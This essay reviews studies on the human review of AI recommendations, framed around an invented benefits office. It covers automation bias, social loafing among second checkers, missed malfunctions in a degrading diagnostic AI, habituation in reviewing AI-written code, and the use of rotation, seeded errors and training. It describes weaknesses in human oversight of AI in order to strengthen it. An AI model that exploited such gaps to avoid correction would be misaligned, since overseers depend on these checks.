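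The reviewer who approved the decision to stop the man's disability benefit could easily fall into this gap. She had 90 seconds and an incomplete summary, so she may feel that there was nothing to decide. A newspaper reader learns only that "a member of staff reviewed the decision" and supposes that she could have refused. She would be in a moral crumple zone, blamed for a choice she did not feel she had. Researchers could test whether outsiders blame her less when they are shown exactly what was on her screen.

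### What people expect to answer for

Feeling responsible may not make people check more carefully. Experiments can study checking more directly by telling people they will have to justify what they did and then counting their errors. Most of this work comes from aviation in the 1990s, with automation much simpler than today's AI.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simplified flight task on a computer. The students kept a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges. An automated aid flagged gauges that needed attention and recommended what to do. It was usually right, but it sometimes failed to flag an event or gave a recommendation that contradicted the gauges. Students who relied on it could therefore make both types of automation bias error: omission, by missing an event the aid hadn't flagged, and commission, by following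 a recommendation despite what the gauges showed.

The experimenters told different groups of students that they would have to justify different aspects of their work. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Expecting to justify something else, such as speed or skill at tracking the target, did not have the same effect. Accountability appears to have directed the students' attention to whatever they expected to be asked about.

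The benefits office's quota also holds reviewers to account, but only for speed if the manager questions those who clear fewer than 300 files and never asks about the files themselves. The evidence from Skitka and colleagues suggests that she shouldn't expect better checking and could get worse. But the experiment can't establish how long the effect lasts, because the students faced only one interview with an experimenter. A reviewer would face the same questions for years and might learn which answers satisfy the manager.

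*Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports an earlier, less encouraging experiment, in which airline pilots flew simulated flights with automation that sometimes failed. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. When the researchers reanalysed the data, though, they found that pilots who already felt accountable for their performance did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots. Those who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation verified its output more often and made fewer errors.

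These later comparisons can't show whether feeling accountable makes pilots check more. Conscientious pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable. If that is the explanation, an office would gain more by hiring conscientious people than by announcing interviews.

The students and the pilots may also have differed in how accountable they already were before the experiments. Airline pilots work under inspection and know that a mistake could end their career or their life, so an experimenter telling them they are accountable adds little. Students in a laboratory start with almost no accountability. A reviewer who never learns how her cases turned out is probably more like the students, so added accountability would help her more than it would help a pilot. This is a guess, since no experiment compared the two groups under the same conditions.

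A later experiment suggests that accountability helps most when the automation is poor. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017) describes 52 students who identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task. They used an automated aid that was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance. A benefits system that is right 98% of the time gives a reviewer far fewer chances to learn that checking is worthwhile.

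### When someone else is checking too

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort on a task when you know that others share it. Psychologists first studied it in activities such as pulling a rope or clapping, where it is hard to tell who contributed what. Adding a second reviewer might cause the same problem, since each can assume that the other will catch what she misses.

In Cymek's (2018) *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people monitored the automated decisions of a simulated chemical plant, either alone or with a partner. Those who worked with a partner and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, the pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the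 pairs did better than one person. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss of effort.

The feedback result fits the accountability experiments. The partners could still check, and they recovered most of their effort once someone was going to look at their individual results. An office could provide such feedback without printing names on its letters, as long as it can use the log to trace each decision to the person who made it.

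In Cymek's 2018 experiment, both partners monitored the plant at the same time. Offices more often arrange checks in sequence, with a second reviewer looking at a file after the first has finished. *Sequential human redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) reports two laboratory experiments on this arrangement. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises them. Participants checked the quality of chemicals in a simulated plant while doing two other tasks. Both checkers were supposedly people, so the experiments test the effect of sharing a check without any AI recommendation.

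In the first experiment, the second checker couldn't see what the first had decided, and neither checker reduced their effort. In the other, second checkers saw the decisions of a partner who made almost no mistakes. They checked much less and missed more defects than people working alone, and they didn't put the saved effort into the tasks for which they alone were responsible. The first checkers, whose work a colleague would see, did not reduce their effort. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than one person working alone.

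Cymek (2024) tested whether this happens when people have only one task. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. A tenth of the images contained an E. Participants used the mouse to move a small window that unblurred the part of the image beneath it, so Cymek could record how much of each image they inspected and for how long.

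In the first of her two experiments, with 60 participants, partners couldn't see each other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. If two people each miss 60% and their errors are independent, both will miss 36%, so together they will find 64%. The pairs did slightly better than that, so nobody appeared to loaf. But pairs also marked more harmless spots, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

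In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partners. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for the first three quarters of the images and absent from the last quarter, which contained nine targets. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds and did not differ significantly from second inspectors in time or in targets found. Pairs found 67% of the nine unmarked targets.

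Second inspectors also marked very few harmless spots, an average of 0.4 over the whole experiment. In a benefits office, a second reviewer who rarely objects will seldom delay a correct decision, but so few objections could show either good judgement or that the reviewer has become reluctant to disagree with a colleague.

These experiments had mixed results on second reviewers. The clearest losses occurred when people had several tasks and either saw a partner's reliable answers or expected no individual feedback. Pairs did well when they worked separately on a single task. The 2024 experiments had about 20 people in each condition and could easily have missed a modest loss of effort, so their failure to find loafing is not strong evidence that it was absent.

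### Inspecting after a robot

A reviewer of AI outputs is always the second checker, because the system processes the file first. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people loaf when the first inspector is a machine. They had 42 students search images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. About half worked alone, while the others received boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected and marked. Participants saw the arm move over real boards and heard it working behind a partition, but it had no inspection software and the researchers had prepared its marks.

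The robot, Panda, marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects (85%), while students working after the robot found 3.3 (66%).

The students who worked after the robot spent as long on the boards as the others and inspected about as much of the surface. They also rated their own effort just as highly and felt just as responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students looked at the defects without taking them in. If a reviewer read files in this way, the problem would not show up in a review system's log of how long each file stayed open and which documents she clicked, or in her answer when asked whether she feels responsible.

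Social loafing is only one possible reason. The students had seen Panda perform perfectly for over an hour, so they may have learned to trust it as they would any reliable tool, which would be ordinary automation bias. They also met no unmarked defects until the end, whereas people working alone had 24 to find in each quarter. Cymek's 2024 paper reviews evidence that people often miss things that rarely appear, even when they work alone. A reviewer who sees 6 wrong recommendations in 300 has the same difficulty whether or not she regards the system as a colleague.

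The evidence is also thin. The result depends on five defects and 42 students, and Cymek and colleagues' test statistic would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. They predicted the direction in advance, which justifies a one-sided test, but the finding needs a larger replication.

### Two reviewers for each case

The benefits office can now reconsider its plan for a second reviewer. Suppose, with invented figures, that each batch of 300 files contains 6 wrong recommendations, and that a careful reviewer working alone catches 60% of them and so misses 2.4 on average. If two such reviewers check every file and their errors are independent, the second also catches 60% of the wrong recommendations that the first misses, so together they miss an average of 6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.96.

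Suppose instead that each reviewer works less carefully because she knows about the other. The first catches 45% of the errors, since a colleague will look at the file anyway, and the second catches 30% of the rest, since a colleague already has. Together they miss 6 × 0.55 × 0.7, or 2.31, about as many as one careful reviewer would miss alone.

| Who checks (invented figures) | Catch rates | Wrong recommendations missed, out of 6 |
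|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 60% | 2.4 |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 60% and 60% | 0.96 |
| Two reviewers, each a quarter less effective | 45% and 45% | 1.82 |
| Two reviewers, the second relying heavily on the first | 45% and 30% | 2.31 |
| Two careful reviewers, with 2 errors that neither can see | 60% and 60% | 2.04 |

The first reviewer's drop from 60% to 45% is a loss of a quarter, the same proportion that Cymek measured in 2018. The second reviewer's drop to 30% is a loss of half, which is more pessimistic than the robot experiment's loss of a little over a fifth. If both reviewers lost a quarter, they would miss 1.82 and still do better than one. In general, two reviewers with equal catch rates and independent errors do better than one careful reviewer if each catches more than about 37%.

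But errors in an office are rarely independent, as the table's last row illustrates. Suppose 2 of the 6 wrong recommendations depend on a doctor's letter that the summary leaves out, so no reviewer can catch them. A reviewer who catches 60% of all six must then catch 90% of the other four. Two such reviewers would together miss only 0.04 of those four on average, but they would still miss both hidden errors, for a total of 2.04. A shared blind spot can therefore make a second check almost as useless as loafing does. Individual feedback wouldn't help, but giving the second reviewer the original documents instead of the same summary might.

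A second check also means either hiring 20 more reviewers or halving the time for each check to 45 seconds, and catch rates may not stay at 60% at that speed. Either way, the experiments support hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second and telling each reviewer how they performed individually. These measures address effort, whereas the theorem about diffusion of responsibility concerns the power to prevent an outcome, which two people can each have whether or not they try.

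### Noticing that the AI is getting worse

In the experiments described so far, the system's error rate stayed the same. A system can also deteriorate, for example because a software update introduces a fault or because new cases no longer resemble its training data. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people using a system notice when this happens. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were doctors still training in a speciality and 11 were experienced doctors.

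Participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds through headphones and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system also classified each recording. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, a figure they took from published work on a real system. But they had set its recommendations by hand, so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something had gone badly wrong.

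Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to listen, commit to a classification and state their confidence before they saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing. It should make people think about the evidence before a recommendation can influence them, and the researchers expected it to help.

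Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, participants agreed with it in 42% of those cases. They would presumably have got some of these wrong anyway, but unaided performance, measured in the group that answered first, did not decline significantly over the session. From the second block onwards, participants did better than the AI but worse than they did without it. Even in the first block, involving a person lowered accuracy from the AI's 90% to 81%.

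Forming a view first did not help. The groups did not differ overall, and in the last block the people who had committed to an answer did worse, at 52% compared with 65%. This casts some doubt on the suggestion, which seemed sensible for groups, that reviewers should record their own views before they see the recommendation. With 24 people in each group, the sample is too small to conclude that the practice does harm, but it did not provide the protection the researchers had hoped for.

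The confidence ratings may explain this. As the AI got worse and contradicted them more often, participants became less confident in their own first answers, although those answers were as good as before. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. They seem to have concluded that they were the ones making mistakes, because they had heard that the AI was 96% accurate. Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative.

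When the researchers asked about the experiment in general terms, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

The experiment exaggerates some difficulties and leaves out others. Few real systems fall from 90% to 0% in 40 cases, and a slow or intermittent decline might be harder to detect. The AI always got worse in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have influenced the results. Participants couldn't examine the patient or consult a colleague, but they also had no other patients waiting. They could replay each recording as often as they liked, while a benefits reviewer with 90 seconds has no time for such repeated checks.

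The doctors' initial classifications stayed sound as the AI got worse, so someone else comparing the two would have seen them diverge, even though most of the doctors noticed nothing and many deferred to the AI. A benefits office could make the same comparison on a small sample of files. Reviewers would decide each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, and an analyst would track how often they disagreed with it.

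Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than doctors to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once. The invented figures for the benefits office illustrate this. Suppose a faulty update raises the system's error rate from 2% to 10%, so that each reviewer receives 30 wrong recommendations a day instead of 6. If the unfamiliar errors shake her confidence and her catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, she overrides 12 a day instead of 3.6. She may think she is having a difficult day and wonder whether she is being too strict, but someone monitoring the whole office would see daily overrides rise from 72 to 240.

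## Field studies of rotation, training and audit

Little research has examined rotating, training or auditing reviewers of AI outputs in real workplaces. No published field study seems to have compared the decisions of reviewers moved between posts with those of reviewers left in place. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability measures for applications built on language models, reports that independent evaluations of human oversight have mostly used simulated conditions. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested how software might choose which outputs to send to a person in public services, but did not observe what reviewers decided.

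*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to prevent fatigue. It also suggests planting errors, which it calls "canaries", and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. Most of the evidence on such proposals comes from older professions that involve checking other people's work, such as accountancy, factory inspection, nursing and airport security.

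### Reviewers who approve more over time

The closest field data on people who review AI outputs come from programming. An AI agent that writes code for a shared project submits a pull request, a proposed change that a person can approve, send back or comment on. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests on the code-sharing site GitHub over about seven months of 2025.

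These people approved 27.9% of requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share they sent back halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people who have seen many harmless requests start to approve by reflex. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which the researchers take as a sign that these reviewers inspected the code less. But the researchers had no measure of code quality, which may have improved because developers updated all four main agents during 2025. Careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code got better.

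The paper recommends rotating reviewers but did not test it, and one of its results raises a doubt about it. Among people who reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rates rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of three agents. If the habit of approving carries over between AI systems, moving a reviewer from one to another may not refresh her attention, though moving her to different work might. The comparison used only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, so this evidence is weak.

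Yu and colleagues also recommend checking on anyone who approves a long run of requests without objecting. That could work on GitHub, where reviewers approve fewer than half of requests, but it would work badly in the benefits office, where the system is right 98% of the time. A careful reviewer there overrides about 3.6 of the 300 files she sees in a day, so she has a 2.7% chance of overriding none. With 20 such reviewers, a rule that flagged anyone who went a day without an override would wrongly flag someone about every other day.

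### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

Accountancy has long had compulsory rotation. Many countries require the partner who leads the audit of a company's accounts to hand over the client after a set number of years. Supporters hope the new partner will notice what her predecessor had stopped seeing, while opponents object that she won't know the client.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, studied Chinese records of audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. They found more adjustments in the new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last year. A fresh perspective can't explain the last-year increase, because the departing partner had audited the same client for years. But departing partners knew that a successor would soon read their files. Some of the benefit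 of rotation may therefore come from expecting a colleague to review one's work, which an office could arrange without rotating anyone.

Other studies found drawbacks to rotation. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) reported that the first year after a handover is difficult even at the four largest accounting firms, and that at other firms the difficulties last for at least three years. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit-Partner Rotations and Tenure* (summarised in CPA Practice Advisor, 2020) covered 2,385 compulsory rotations at the six largest US firms from 2008 to 2014. On average, audit quality did not depend on how long the partner had served the client, except that companies announced more restatements (corrections to published accounts) in the first two years after a rotation. The number of announcements can't show whether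 the new partners were finding their predecessors' mistakes or making more of their own.

Rotation may also fail when everyone knows it is temporary. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* examined partners who returned to a client after the required time away. These partners tended to treat their former clients more favourably and were more likely to return to companies that had just had large adjustments under another partner.

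In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed a much larger sample, 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors worked for a private company that checked whether suppliers to international brands obeyed rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. When at least one auditor had visited the factory before, the team recorded 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5.

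Factories also fix problems between visits, so later audits should find fewer violations. Short and colleagues controlled for this using the number of times the company had audited each factory. They also learned from interviews that the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending lenient auditors back on purpose. They recommend regular rotation, but auditors who had visited a factory before recorded only slightly fewer violations. The drop was half as large as the 8% drop they found when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit.

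Both professions use rotation partly to keep checkers from becoming friendly with the people they check. A reviewer of random files has little chance to form such friendships. Rotating her also loses little knowledge of individual cases, but it can lose her knowledge of the AI system. After six months she may know that it misreads handwritten doctors' letters, something a colleague from another desk will have to learn.

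Some invented figures show how this loss depends on how often reviewers rotate. Suppose a reviewer sees about 110 wrong recommendations a month, and catches 40% of them in her first month on a new system and 60% after that. Each move then leads her to miss about 22 more errors. If she moves twice a year, she misses about 44 more errors a year than if she had stayed. If she moves every month, she never gets past 40% and misses about 264 more. Rotation would be worthwhile only if fresh attention caught enough extra errors to outweigh these misses.

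### When the checker has to sign

One argument for putting names on decisions is that people will check more carefully if they expect to be identified. Britain in effect tested this on auditors when it began requiring the lead partner to sign the audit report in their own name, not just the firm's. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found better audits in the first year of the requirement. Companies had smaller abnormal accruals, which are gaps between profit and cash that the business doesn't explain and that may mean managers have manipulated the figures. Fewer companies reached an earnings threshold that tempts managers to do this, and auditors included reservations in their reports more often. Audits also became more expensive.

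In the United States, the audit regulator required firms to disclose the lead partner's name for reports issued from 31 January 2017. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported better audits in the first year. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found improvements on several measures of audit quality when they compared the same companies before and after the rule. They then added two comparison groups that the rule had not affected at the time, companies that had already named the partner at their annual meetings and companies whose audit reports came out just before the start date. When compared with these groups, eight of nine measures showed no significant effect, so the before-and-after improvement probably had other causes.

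Cunningham and colleagues point to several differences between the countries. An American partner still signs only the firm's name on the report, and the firm discloses her name on a separate form that it may file up to 35 days later. That removes whatever psychological effect signing has. American auditors also face more lawsuits and closer supervision than auditors elsewhere, so a name on a form may have added little to the accountability they already felt. Investors may not have paid much attention to the names either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early research found no significant market reaction when the names appeared.

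The Netherlands, whose legal and accounting environment resembles Britain's, also made audit partners sign their own names. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner* compared Dutch audits under this requirement with earlier Dutch audits and with British ones, and found no substantial change. Signing the report therefore doesn't reliably improve the work. The explanations above are plausible, but something else about Britain at the time may account for part of the result there.

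An audit partner signs one report after months of work by a team, whereas a reviewer would sign 300 decisions a day, one every 90 seconds, so signing is likely to become a reflex. But the reviewer starts with much less accountability than an American audit partner, so signing her name could add more of it if somebody uses the name to question her.

### Who picks and pays the checker

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, which was often too low to cover the cost of taking the readings. The researchers persuaded the regulator to try a different arrangement at about half of 473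 plants, with that half chosen at random.

They changed four things at those plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
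- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new arrangement cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest reduced it most, presumably because their operators expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

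Some auditors worked at both kinds of plant in the same season, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This counts against relying on hiring conscientious people without changing their working conditions.

The trial also bears on whether being replaceable weakens accountability. Auditors had become more interchangeable to the plant, which had to accept whichever one it drew. But each auditor was more accountable than before, because someone might repeat the measurement and compare the results. Rotation alone had achieved little. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the false readings had continued.

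Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They do have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped independently of the other changes. The closest equivalent for an AI system is an external auditor whom the supplier hires to certify its product, and all four changes might apply there. The 20 reviewers already get their files at random and their wages from the office, so only the back-checks and the reward for accuracy would be new for them. Pollution also has a true level that a second engineer can measure, unlike "good cause" for missing an appointment.

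### Nurses who check each other

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dose before a patient receives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always carried out the required checks, but rarely did so independently. Usually the check was "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew what answer to expect, for instance because the first nurse had just told her the calculated dose. Doses with a primed check had no fewer errors than doses checked by one nurse alone, and the errors were no less serious. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

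Records of these checks would have looked excellent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a research review, warns that a record of a completed check does not prove that anyone checked independently. Laboratory studies of second inspectors had already found that people sometimes look less carefully when they can see a reliable colleague's answer. The hospital study suggests that a second check can lose its value in daily practice even when everyone follows the rule.

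A reviewer of AI outputs normally makes a primed check, because the recommendation is on her screen when she opens the file. The comparison with the second nurse has limits. The nurse is checking a colleague who may be standing beside her, and contradicting a colleague can be more awkward than contradicting software. But the nurse can also look at the actual drug and prescription, while the reviewer may have only the system's summary.

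Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked doses that didn't require it. Perhaps nurses asked for help when they had a doubt, which would suggest that a second check helps most when someone has a reason to want it. Or perhaps the nurses who asked were more careful and would have made fewer errors anyway. We can't tell which explanation is right from an observational study.

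The wider evidence doesn't settle whether double checks reduce errors. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single ones. They noted that most of the comparisons did not establish whether the checks were independent. An Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, had mixed results. The odds of reporting frequent errors were six times as high in units that double-checked only the most dangerous drugs as in units that double-checked every drug. However, units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the second check was preventing errors. The survey also relied on the units' own reports, and a unit that looks harder for errors may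 report more of them.

### Planting errors in the queue

Airports use fake threats to test whether screeners are checking bags carefully, because waiting for real errors is slow. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun or a knife into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener marks the bag as suspicious or lets it through, the software displays a message that the object was a test. This lets the airport measure how often each screener catches a weapon.

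Real weapons are very rare, and rarity makes people more likely to miss them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in 100 did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found a similar effect among newly trained airport screeners.

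If the benefits office tests its staff on files of which half are wrong, the test will probably overstate how well they catch errors in the real queue, where only 2% are wrong. Seeding errors in the ordinary queue avoids this problem, as long as they are few and look like real ones. X-ray images and claim files differ too much to expect the same percentages, even if people tend to miss more in both when what they are looking for is rare.

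An office could also use seeded errors to make errors more common. Adding one a day would only raise a reviewer's total from 6 wrong files to 7. To raise the share of wrong files to 10%, the office would have to add about 27 a day to each reviewer's 300 files. Checking those would take the reviewer 40 minutes, so the office would have to cut the quota or hire more people.

The software would also have to stop a seeded error from taking effect if the reviewer approved it. Unlike a missed picture of a gun, which harms no one, an approved false recommendation could stop a real person's payments. Invented claimants would be safest, provided their files were as untidy as real ones.

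### How many seeded errors make a record

Suppose that the office adds one seeded error a day to each reviewer's queue. After a while it can calculate her catch rate, but with only a few errors to go on, luck will have a large influence on the result. The usual measure of this influence is the standard error. For a true catch rate *p* and *n* seeded errors, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In about 95% of cases, the measured rate will fall within two standard errors of the true one. For a reviewer who really catches 60%, the figures are as follows:

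| Seeded errors | Time needed at one a day | Standard error | Likely range of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | One month | 11.5 points | 37% to 83% |
| 25 | Five weeks | 9.8 points | 41% to 79% |
| 100 | Five and a half months | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% |
| 220 | One year | 3.3 points | 54% to 66% |

A month's results are almost useless for comparing careful reviewers. If one reviewer catches 60% of seeded errors and another catches 45%, the difference is about as large as its standard error when each has had 25 seeded errors, so the weaker reviewer would quite often score higher. With 100 each, the difference is about twice its standard error, which is enough to justify a conversation with the weaker reviewer but hardly enough to justify dismissal.

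Two weeks of seeded errors can show that a reviewer is approving everything unread, but ranking the reviewers who do read takes most of a year. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors has only a 1% chance of missing five seeded errors in a row, and about one chance in 10,000 of missing ten.

Rotation interferes with this record if the log identifies desks rather than people. Suppose the office moves its reviewers every month, and 12 of them sit in turn at the desk labelled "reviewer 14". At the end of the year, the manager has results from 220 seeded errors for that desk and knows its average catch rate to within a few points, but she knows almost nothing about any of the 12 people, since each contributed only about 18 results. If the record follows each person from desk to desk, she has 220 results per person, and each individual catch rate has a standard error of 3.3 points. A permanent staff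 code that only auditors can match to a name would be enough to link the results to each person.

Even a record kept for each reviewer across rotations has to account for which systems she reviewed. A reviewer who spent the autumn on a system whose errors are easy to spot will look better than a colleague whose system made errors that were harder to spot. The office could plant the same set of errors for everyone who works at a given desk and compare each reviewer with the others who saw that set.

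Testing a reviewer with seeded errors takes far less time than rechecking her real decisions. A hundred seeded errors take her two and a half hours, plus the time someone spends preparing them, and several reviewers can receive the same ones. Rechecking 10% of her files would take auditors 550 hours a year and turn up about 132 real errors to judge her by. The standard error would be 4.3 points, only slightly smaller than with the hundred seeded errors.

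The recheck, however, can find errors that nobody thought to plant. If the office doesn't know that the system's summaries leave out doctors' letters, it won't seed an error that depends on one, and every reviewer may score well while the hospital cases continue to be wrong. An auditor who opens the original documents might notice the omission. The office also has to count how often each reviewer overturns recommendations it knows to be correct, since a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all the seeded errors.

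### What practice with known errors teaches

The same planted errors can serve for training. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback worked. Afterwards, volunteers missed fewer targets even when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

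Wolfe and colleagues explain the effect of rarity as a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target. The practice bursts reset this threshold but did not make people better at telling targets from other items. With a lower threshold, people catch more targets but also raise more false alarms. In the benefits office, a reviewer could begin each shift with half an hour of practice on 20 files, half of them wrong. She would then probably stop more wrong recommendations and question more correct ones. She sees 294 correct ones a day, so each extra percentage point of false alarms would mean about three more claimants a day whose files she questioned needlessly. That may be acceptable when the recommendation is to stop someone's income, but less so when it is to make a small adjustment.

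Training in how to detect violations also seems to help factory auditors. Short and colleagues found that each additional course in auditing skills taken by a team's best-trained member, such as how to interpret national labour law or spot a falsified payroll, was associated with 0.14 more recorded violations. By that estimate, a team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses rather than two would record about one more violation. Teams that included someone with a postgraduate degree did not record significantly more violations, nor did teams trained in a particular certification scheme or a brand's own standards. The courses were not randomly assigned, so keen auditors may have chosen to take more of them. Still, the results suggest that a benefits office should teach its reviewers to recognise the system's errors before teaching them the office's oversight policy.

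Exercises with planted errors can also reveal what people overlook. In the Swiss-style "room of horrors", hospital staff enter a simulated patient's room and look for hazards that trainers have hidden.

Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, which concerned strong painkillers, spotted or avoided a median of 6 out of 8 planted problems. But only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record. Participants completed a median of 1 of the 7 double-check steps, so an auditor who looked only at completed steps would have badly underestimated how many problems they found.

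### Losing the skill to check

Practice matters more if working with AI erodes skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who use a camera to check the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the doctors began using it regularly. The share of these examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The likely range for the true fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the fall could have been quite small. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

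The study was observational, and other things had changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even with their skills intact. Other researchers who followed the long-term use of similar software reported steady detection and no evidence of deskilling, though they agreed that their result called for caution.

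Skill loss is a real possibility, but the evidence hasn't established it. It would harm human review because a reviewer needs to be able to decide a claim herself to notice when the system has decided it badly. A doctor who learned to find adenomas before AI arrived had the skill at one time, but a reviewer who joined the benefits office last year may never have decided a claim without a recommendation in front of her.

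*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted work, which is better justified here than moving them between desks. If reviewers already decide a small sample of files before they see the recommendation, so that an analyst can tell when the system is failing, the same files would keep them in practice. Working from the original documents might take ten minutes a file, so five files would take 50 minutes of a 450-minute day.

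### Judgement or uniformity

Short and colleagues think an auditing firm is reliable when different teams produce indistinguishable reports. By that standard, training succeeds when it makes checkers interchangeable. Whether a factory's fire exit is blocked is a matter of fact, and workers are safer if every auditor would report it. Similarly, nobody benefits if one reviewer notices that a payslip contradicts a claimant's declared income and another misses it.

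Agreement between reviewers is a poorer guide when the rule leaves room for judgement. All 20 reviewers might learn from the same course that missing an appointment without phoning counts as refusing to cooperate. They would then all wrongly decide that the man who was in hospital had refused to cooperate, and an office that scored its training by how often reviewers agreed would give the course full marks.

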